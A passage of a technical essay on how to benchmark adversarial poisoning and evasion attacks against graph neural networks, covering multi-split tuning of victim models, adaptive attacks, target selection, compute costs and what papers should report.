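This looks paradoxical, because an attacker who may use any class can always choose to use only two. It happens because the attack overfits. It finds the best changes for a linear surrogate trained with squared error, but the victim trains with cross-entropy. At 15%, switching from squared error to cross-entropy restored 6.0 points of accuracy after the any-class attack and only 0.7 after the two-class attack. The any-class attack had used its extra freedom to exploit details of the surrogate that the victim didn't share, which would have improved its score in a benchmark with an untuned victim.

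### When retuning on clean labels makes sense

Lingam and colleagues point out that a developer with clean validation labels could train on them and throw away the poisoned training labels. In citation graphs, the validation and training sets are often the same size, so the developer would have just as many labels to train on. It is therefore odd to assume that a developer would have clean labels and use them only for tuning.

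In the image experiments, the trusted set was a tenth or a fifth the size of the training set, and at least 65% of the training images were still clean. Discarding those clean images could reduce accuracy a lot, so it makes more sense to use the trusted images for tuning than as the only training data. But telling a 0 from an 8 is easy, and 500 clean images may be plenty to train on, so retuning has to beat a classifier trained on the trusted images alone.

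A benchmark with a retuned victim should therefore state how much clean data the developer has and include that baseline. If the developer has none, tuning has to use poisoned labels, as in the protocol of Lingam and colleagues. The choice between clean and poisoned validation labels affects how strong every attack appears. It may also change how the attacks rank, since some gain more than others when these labels are poisoned.

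### Tuned for robustness

A developer who expects an attack can simulate one during tuning and pick the configuration that is most robust to it. This sometimes has almost no downside, as with the weight-decay values that Pang and colleagues tried.

In other cases, robustness comes with a large loss of clean accuracy. The large constant $\lambda$ protected the classifier well against poison but made it worse when the data was clean. A developer has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up, and anyone who tunes a benchmark's models for robustness has to make the same decision and report it.

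The attack that the developer simulates during tuning also matters. With Zimmer and Karame's image networks, tuning the learning rate against transfer attacks would leave the model more exposed to query attacks, and vice versa. If the benchmark then ranks those two attacks, the one used in tuning will look weak largely because the developer prepared for it. One remedy is to tune against some attacks and test with others, much as researchers keep validation and test data separate.

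The misclassification rate is also a poor target for tuning. Ngo and colleagues report that every attack, at any budget, had a 0% misclassification rate against a defence called GNNGuard on the Chameleon graph. GNNGuard estimates how relevant a node's neighbours are from their similarity to the node, and drops edges that look irrelevant. Linked pages in Chameleon are mostly dissimilar, so it dropped every edge in the graph. This made attacks on edges ineffective, but the model also lost whatever it could have learned from the edges.

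The misclassification rate does not reflect this loss because it counts only targets that the victim classified correctly before the attack. Suppose one model is right on 82% of nodes and an attack flips 30% of those, while another is right on 50% and never changes its answer. If the targets are typical nodes, the first model is still right on 57% under attack and the second on 50%. Tuning for the lowest misclassification rate would select the second. It is safer to tune for accuracy on all attacked nodes, including those the model got wrong before the attack.

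### Met by an adaptive attack

The strongest objection to this approach comes from security research. A real attacker studies the system and looks for whatever breaks it, rather than picking a published method and accepting its average result. On this view, averaging over tuned victims precisely measures the wrong thing, and a defence deserves trust only if it survives an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of how the defence works.

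Researchers working on images learned this from a series of defences that looked strong until someone attacked them directly. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) tested graph defences the same way, designing attacks for each of seven defences. According to Lingam and colleagues, these attacks could still manipulate almost all of the models. Ngo and colleagues cite the paper as a warning that graph research had not yet learned this lesson.

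Even so, Ngo and colleagues leave fully adaptive attacks out of their benchmark because they want to model a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy. Most of their attacks therefore use a GCN-based surrogate, whatever the defence.

Under these conditions, GNNGuard is the best defence on the three citation graphs. With one changed edge, its average misclassification rate over all attacks was 5.0% for evasion and 5.9% for poisoning. On Cora, the six published attacks made a plain GCN misclassify 26% to 32% of targets at test time, compared with 7% to 8% for GNNGuard.

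The results for the simple baseline, L¹D-RND, are a reason to read this ranking narrowly. It uses no surrogate, and chooses edges partly at random and partly by the nodes' connections and features. Against a plain GCN on PubMed it was far weaker than the published attacks, with a rate of 10.9% against at least 29.6%. Against GNNGuard it was the strongest, with 6.5% against at most 4.3%. The published attacks' changes were optimised for a model that keeps suspicious edges, which did not help against one that drops them. An attacker who knew about the filter would look for edges that pass it. The result shows that GNNGuard stops attacks designed for a GCN, but not how well it would stop an attack designed for GNNGuard.

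### When the adaptive version does worse

Ngo and colleagues did run one adaptive comparison. They let the PR-BCD attack optimise its changes directly on two defended models, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and compared it with the usual version, which uses a GCN surrogate. They describe the differences as marginal, and on average the two versions came out close. The gap was larger for RobustGCN on Cora. With changes made at test time, the misclassification rates were:

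| Edges changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised on a GCN surrogate | 32.4% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Optimised on RobustGCN itself | 27.7% | 49.3% | 56.1% | 60.5% | 62.9% |

The adaptive version is weaker at every budget. With a budget of two edges, the gap is 8.7 points, which is 2.7 standard errors if we count five independent results and 4.7 if we count 15. One caption in the paper labels the other row "adaptive", but the labels everywhere else support this reading. If the caption were right, the adaptive attack would be stronger by the same margins, so the difference would still be more than marginal.

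An attacker who can inspect the victim should never do worse than one who can't, because they could try both sets of changes on the victim at test time and keep whichever works. When an adaptive attack scores lower, its search has missed changes that the other attack found. The small average difference is therefore weak evidence that knowing the defence doesn't help. It may only mean that this way of using the knowledge works badly on these two models.

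Lingam and colleagues found the same problem with label poisoning. Their adaptive attacks followed the victim's actual training for 15 epochs and adjusted the labels accordingly, but on average they did less damage than attacks computed on a simple linear surrogate. The surrogate only approximates the victim, but a standard solver can find its optimal label changes exactly, whereas the adaptive search found poor ones. An adaptive attack is therefore not necessarily the worst case. The attacker's search needs testing too, and the simplest test is to check that the adaptive attack does more damage than every transferred attack.

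### Worst cases still need averages

A benchmark still needs several splits when it takes the worst case over attacks. The attacker chooses the attack, but usually can't control which nodes the developer labels or which configuration tuning selects. Both still vary by chance, so a defence that survives an adaptive attack on one split may fail on another.

What changes is where the maximum goes. In the notation used for $\mu(a)$, leaving out the seed, an ordinary benchmark averages each attack over splits and then looks for the highest average. An attacker who can inspect the victim picks the best attack for the model at hand, so the maximum belongs inside the average:

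$$\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[M(a;\hat\lambda(S),S)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\max_a M(a;\hat\lambda(S),S)\Big].$$

Suppose attack A succeeds on 40% of targets on one split and 20% on another, while attack B succeeds on 25% and 35%. Both average 30%, so they would tie in a benchmark, and the estimated risk would be 30%. An attacker who picks the better attack for each split succeeds on 37.5% of targets on average.

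A benchmark can also count a target as lost if any attack changes its prediction. This is sound for test-time attacks, because each success is a real failure of a particular trained model. Poisoning needs more care, because retraining can flip a borderline node's prediction by chance, and these chance flips add up as more attacks are tried. Training several victims on each poisoned graph would help separate chance flips from those caused by the attack.

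The two kinds of benchmark can thus disagree about a defence without either being wrong. Results against attacks built for other models matter to a developer who mainly worries about people reusing published code. A developer who expects attackers to study the system needs results against adaptive attacks, as does a researcher who claims that a defence works in general. For evasion, adding these results takes little extra work, because an adaptive attack can use the victims already tuned for the other benchmark. Ngo and colleagues, for example, have already tuned GNNGuard on five splits of each citation graph, so an attack designed for it would need no further tuning of the victim.

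## What does a multi-split protocol require in practice?

Ngo and colleagues print their protocol as two short algorithms. The inner one tunes a model on one split, and the outer one repeats this for every split and then runs the attacks. The nesting comes from Errica and colleagues, who printed a similar pair for networks that classify whole graphs. With the attacks added, the protocol is:

1. Draw $K$ random splits of the graph's nodes.
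2. On each split, train the victim with every configuration in the grid and keep the one with the best validation accuracy.
3. Train the victim $R$ times with that configuration, using a new seed each time.
4. For each trained victim, choose targets among the test nodes that it classifies correctly.
5. Attack one target at a time, going back to the clean graph before the next.
6. To score evasion, run the trained victim on the altered graph and check its prediction for the target.
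7. To score poisoning, train a new victim on the altered graph with the same configuration, and check that victim's prediction.
8. Average over targets, runs and splits.

### One split from start to finish

Suppose the victim is a GCN on Cora and the attack may change one edge. The GCN's grid has seven hyperparameters with three values each: layers, hidden units, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and the way of combining neighbours. That makes $3^7=2{,}187$ configurations. With the benchmark's sizes and invented outcomes, one split might go like this:

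| Stage | Trainings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 2,187 | The winner has two layers and gets 225 of 270 validation nodes right |
| Final victims | 3 | They get 1,780, 1,771 and 1,792 of 2,170 test nodes right |
| Evasion, 50 targets per victim | 0 | 14, 16 and 12 targets wrong |
| Poisoning, same targets | 150 | 17, 15 and 16 targets wrong |

The misclassification rate on this split is 42 out of 150, or 28%, for evasion and 48 out of 150, or 32%, for poisoning. If the other four splits gave evasion rates of 31%, 26%, 33% and 27%, the benchmark would report the mean of all five, 29%. The selected configuration might have two layers on this split and three on the next.

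The printed pseudocode records a 1 when the victim's prediction for the target is still correct after the attack and a 0 otherwise, so its average is the accuracy on the targets rather than the error rate. Following it literally would give 72% and 68% for this split. The published rates mostly rise as the budget grows, as error rates should, so the mistake is probably only in the pseudocode.

The inner algorithm seems to contain another slip, which would do more harm if copied. Its training step receives the test nodes, while the outer algorithm's training step receives the validation nodes. GCN training stops after 50 epochs without improvement on the validation set, so if test nodes were used there instead, test labels would determine when each of the 2,187 candidates stops training. A reimplementation should follow the paper's text, which limits selection to the training and validation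 parts.

### What each rule prevents

Every model and every attack should run on the same splits. Otherwise an attack can gain a few points because its splits happened to produce models that are easier to attack. Errica and colleagues computed all their splits in advance for this reason. *Graph as a feature* (2024), which compares a form of logistic regression with graph neural networks, achieves the same effect by fixing the random seeds that define the splits. It's easy to get this wrong. Errica and colleagues found that the code for DiffPool, a network for classifying graphs, split the data at random without setting a seed, so every run used different splits.

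Attack benchmarks also have to use the same trained victims for every attack. In the code that Ngo and colleagues released, each command runs one attack against one victim architecture, so it presumably retrains the victim for each attack. Training on GPUs often isn't exactly repeatable even with the same seed, so two attacks could face slightly different victims and therefore different targets. Saving and reusing each trained victim and its list of targets avoids this.

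Researchers must not use test labels in any choice they make before the final evaluation. The developers of GIN, one of the victim architectures in the benchmark, originally reported validation accuracy as their result. In the reruns by Errica and colleagues, average validation accuracy was never lower than test accuracy. On a single graph, researchers can withhold only the labels of the test nodes, because the nodes themselves are part of the training graph.

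The same rule should cover the attack's own settings. SGA, for example, divides its surrogate's scores by 5. A researcher who tried ten divisors on the test targets and reported the best result would overestimate the attack's strength, just as a winning configuration's validation score overestimates its accuracy. Trying the divisors on validation nodes and then attacking the test nodes once avoids this.

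Surrogates need tuning as well, or an attack may look weak only because its surrogate was badly trained. Ngo and colleagues tune surrogates on each split, with grids that only roughly match the victims' grids, although they describe them as the same. The GCN surrogate has 243 configurations and the GCN victim has 2,187, because the surrogate's batch size and way of combining neighbours don't vary. The other surrogate, SGC, also has 243, so no attack had a larger surrogate search than another.

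Publishing the splits and chosen configurations lets other researchers check the results and saves them most of the work. Ngo and colleagues released both, so someone with a new evasion attack can train the tuned GCN 15 times on Cora and skip the 10,935 trainings that found its five configurations. Such openness was once rare. Of four graph classification papers that Errica and colleagues checked for it, two provided their splits and none provided code for model selection.

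A smaller precaution is to stratify the splits, so that each part has the same mix of classes as the whole graph. Both Errica et al. and *Graph as a feature* do this. Stratifying removes one source of variation between splits, which matters most when a class has few labelled nodes.

### How much tuning is equal tuning?

As mentioned earlier, the benchmark tried 4,374 configurations of GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the graph, but only six of GCN-Jaccard, which deletes edges between dissimilar nodes before training a GCN. Counting configurations gives only part of the picture, because some models train much faster than others. Multiplying each grid's size by the average training time that Ngo and colleagues report for Cora gives a rough cost of tuning on one split:

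| Defence | Configurations | Seconds per training | Tuning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAND | 4,374 | 6.5 | 7.8 hours |
| RUNG | 216 | 130.5 | 7.8 hours |
| ElasticGNN | 1,296 | 5.0 | 1.8 hours |
| GCORN | 27 | 55.0 | 25 minutes |
| GNNGuard | 48 | 1.9 | 1.5 minutes |
| GCN-Jaccard | 6 | 1.2 | 7 seconds |

GRAND had 20 times as many configurations as RUNG, but tuning them took about the same time.

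The figure of six configurations for GCN-Jaccard probably exaggerates the inequality. GARNET, another defence that cleans the graph before a GCN trains on it, has 48 configurations, all of them combinations of settings for its cleaning step. The released code has a separate tuning script for such cleaning steps. The GCN in these defences therefore probably uses a configuration from its own search of 2,187, and GCN-Jaccard's six configurations are in addition to those.

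Researchers have defined equal effort in several ways. Shchur and colleagues applied the same search strategy to every model and capped the number of trainable weights. Their listed values still give 980 combinations for GCN and 6,860 for GAT, because GAT has an additional dropout rate with seven values. *A pipeline for fair comparison of graph neural networks in node classification* (2020) also controls the number of parameters. Errica and colleagues kept their grids between 32 and 72 configurations and tried to keep the models' maximum sizes similar.

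A cap on weights stops a model from winning because it is bigger, but it does little to equalise the hyperparameter search. For example, GCN-Jaccard's filter adds a threshold to tune without adding any weights. Giving every model the same number of configurations disadvantages models with many hyperparameters, since 50 trials cover less of their range, while equal computing time favours models that train quickly. Equal time seems best when the benchmark is meant to represent developers with a fixed budget, but any of these definitions is defensible if the paper states which one it uses.

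Unequal searches matter mainly for comparisons between defences, and even there the direction of the effect isn't obvious. Tuning maximised clean accuracy, so GRAND's larger search may not have made it any harder to attack. GNNGuard, with a search of only 48 configurations, was the most robust defence on the citation graphs.

Researchers can check the effect of GRAND's larger hyperparameter search without further tuning if they saved the validation score of every configuration. They could draw 48 of GRAND's 4,374 configurations at random, the same number GNNGuard had, and attack the model with the best validation score. Repeating this a few times would show how GRAND performs with an equal number of trials.

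### Choosing the targets

Each trained victim in the benchmark faces attacks on 50 test nodes, all of which it classifies correctly on the clean graph:

- the 10 with the most edges
- the 10 with the fewest edges
- the 10 with the largest margins
- the 10 with the smallest margins
- 10 at random

The usual rule, which goes back to Nettack, selects 10 nodes with large margins, 10 with small margins and 20 at random. Ngo and colleagues added the groups based on number of edges because well-connected nodes are much harder to attack. For three of the strongest attacks on undefended models, the average misclassification rate on Cora was 88% for nodes with one edge, 61% for nodes with five and 18% for nodes with 15. The decline isn't smooth, and the rates for well-connected nodes vary a lot.

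Including these groups lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 percentage points on average. The drop was 15.0 points on PubMed, 7.5 on CiteSeer and 6.9 on Cora. The largest single drop was 26.9 points, for PGD against a GCN on PubMed with three edges changed at test time. The order of the attacks changed much less, and for a given victim model, an attack's average rank usually moved by less than one place and never by more than 1.7. Success rates from papers with different target rules are therefore not comparable, even where the papers rank the attacks in the same order.

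The average over 50 targets doesn't describe a typical node. Suppose an attack succeeds on these shares of each group:

| Most edges | Fewest edges | Largest margins | Smallest margins | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 90% | 40% |

The 50-node rule gives 42%, Nettack's rule gives 45%, and the best estimate for a randomly chosen node is 40%. All three are correct, but they measure different quantities. Reporting each group of nodes separately lets readers choose the measure they need. However, with only ten random targets per run, an estimate of 40% from those targets alone has a standard error of at least 4 points over 15 runs.

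The rule also makes the targets depend on the victim model. If one model classifies 82% of the test nodes correctly and another 60%, many of the first model's possible targets are excluded for the second. Those are often borderline nodes, which are the easiest to attack, so the less accurate model can look more robust. Comparing the two on nodes that both classify correctly removes this advantage but leaves out the nodes on which they differ most, so it makes sense to report each model's clean accuracy as well.

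Many papers in Cora have only one edge, so choosing "the 10 with the fewest" requires a way to break ties. The rule also needs to cover nodes that qualify for two groups, for example by having both many edges and a large margin. Publishing the list of targets resolves both ambiguities.

### What the protocol costs

Tuning the GCN took 2,187 training runs per split, so three citation graphs with five splits each required $2{,}187\times 15=32{,}805$ runs. Tuning GRAND on all its datasets took 109,350 runs, almost a third of the tuning in the benchmark.

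Ngo and colleagues report 354,501 trainings for tuning and 98,960 for evaluating attacks, or 453,461 altogether, but the entries for tuning add up to only 340,350. The difference of 14,151 is exactly the sum of the column that lists the number of configurations per model, so that column was probably added in by mistake.

The entries for the attacks add up to 92,210, which is 6,750 less than the printed total. The mistake is probably in the entry for feature attacks, which lists 2,250 trainings. Those experiments have 600 results at 15 trainings each, which makes 9,000, exactly 6,750 more. However, the paper elsewhere mentions "over 446,000" experiments, which matches the sum using 2,250. With both corrections, the total is 439,310. Tuning accounts for 77% of that, and the share barely changes if 2,250 is correct.

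That share depends on how one counts poisoning, though. The paper counts 15 trainings for each result, one for each combination of split and seed. But the printed algorithm trains a new victim for every poisoned target, which makes 750 trainings per result. For a GCN on Cora, with seven attacks and five budgets, the two ways of counting give very different pictures:

| | Trainings |
|---|---|
| Tuning on five splits | 10,935 |
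| Poisoning, by the paper's count | 525 |
| Poisoning, by the printed algorithm | 26,250 |

If the experiments followed the algorithm, retraining took more than twice as much computation as tuning. A benchmark restricted to evasion needs no retraining, because every attack can be run at every budget on the same 15 trained victim models.

Retraining can even make an experiment impossible. On PubMed, GCORN took an average of 4,605 seconds to train. Tuning its 27 configurations on one split would take about 35 hours, but retraining it for 50 targets and three seeds would take 192 hours for a single attack and budget. Ngo and colleagues capped each job at 120 hours and list GCORN and RUNG on PubMed as out of resources. These defences' averages on citation graphs therefore cover two graphs instead of three. Such a time limit excludes slow models from the largest graphs, so the results aren't missing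 at random.

The attacks also take time. On the large citation graph OGB-arXiv, Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target with a budget of one edge. Attacking 50 targets for each of three victims would take about 52 hours, and larger budgets take longer. Only SGA, PR-BCD and the simple baseline finished within the limit, against two victim architectures. Tuning those two victims and two surrogates on the single ready-made split took 4,860 trainings, so five splits would have taken 24,300.

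### Cheaper designs

The easiest saving is to try fewer configurations. Suppose a researcher draws configurations at random from the grid instead of trying them all. Each draw has a 95% chance of missing the best 5% of the grid, so the chance that 60 draws include at least one of the best 5% is

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.954.$$

This holds for a grid of any size. For the GCN, trying 60 configurations instead of 2,187 reduces tuning compute by a factor of 36. On OGB-arXiv, trying 60 configurations for each of the four models on five splits would take 1,200 training runs, a quarter of the number the full grids took on one split.

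The guarantee applies to a single split. The chance of drawing at least one configuration from the best 5% on all five splits is only 79%, though 90 draws per split raise it to 95%. Even when a good configuration is among the candidates, noise in the validation score may lead to another being selected. And if nearly the whole grid is poor, the best 5% may be poor too.

Searching only 60 configurations probably loses little on a graph like Cora, because 270 validation nodes can't separate the best 109 configurations from one another. A shorter search is also less likely to fit noise in the validation set. However, the benchmark then estimates the vulnerability of a victim whose developer tried 60 configurations rather than all of them, which may be the more realistic case. Drawing a new set of 60 for each split is better than reusing the same set, since an unlucky draw then affects only one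 split.

Another option is to test fewer attacks on more splits. The estimate above was that separating PR-BCD from Nettack on Cora could take around 50 splits. This table shows the number of victim trainings for several designs with a GCN and 50 targets per run, leaving out the surrogates:

| Design | Per split | Splits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven attacks, five budgets, full grid, three seeds | 7,440 | 5 | 37,200 |
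| Two attacks, one budget, full grid, one seed | 2,288 | 50 | 114,400 |
| Two attacks, one budget, 60 configurations, one seed | 161 | 50 | 8,050 |
| The same, evasion only | 61 | 50 | 3,050 |

With random search, a well-powered comparison of two attacks takes less than a quarter of the compute of a broad survey on five splits, but it does not cover the other five attacks or the other budgets. It is often the right choice for someone claiming that a new attack beats the best existing one.

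In a poisoning evaluation, a researcher could cut retraining by a factor of 50 by applying the changes for all 50 targets at once and training a single victim on the result, instead of a new victim for each target. But a target may then change class because of an edge meant for one of its neighbours, so the results no longer measure an attack on a single node.

A more common way to save computation is to tune on one split and reuse the configuration on the others. DGCNN's developers tuned the learning rate and number of epochs of their network, which also classifies graphs, this way. Errica and colleagues call the practice acceptable but warn that performance may suffer. Reuse cuts the GCN's tuning on Cora from 10,935 training runs to 2,187. As explained earlier, though, extra splits can't remove the error that comes from relying on one round of tuning. Reuse also leaks test data into tuning.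 Because each test part contains 80% of the nodes, about 80% of the validation nodes used to choose the configuration become test nodes on any other split.

Researchers who don't have the resources to tune at all can still run a sensitivity check. They can pick perhaps five plausible configurations, including the usual default and some that differ in depth and weight decay, and run every attack on each. With five splits and three seeds, that takes 75 training runs before any poisoning. A minimal version is easy with the code from Ngo and colleagues, which has an option to switch a victim between its tuned and default configurations.

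If one attack leads by a wide margin under all five configurations, tuning is unlikely to reverse the order. If the order changes between configurations, a result from any single one would be misleading, but the researchers still don't know which order a tuned victim would give. In either case, they can't estimate $\mu(a)$ from this check, because it doesn't show how often tuning would choose each configuration.

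### What a paper should report

- The number of splits, how the researchers drew them, and the files that define them.
- The grid or search range for every victim, defence and surrogate, with the number of configurations tried and the computing time.
- The configuration chosen on each split, with its validation accuracy and clean test accuracy.
- The rule for choosing targets, the resulting lists, and separate results for each group of targets.
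- For poisoning, whether each target had its own retrained victim, and whether tuning took place before or after the attack.
- Each attack's result for every split and seed, and what any "±" covers.
- Every experiment that ran out of time or memory.
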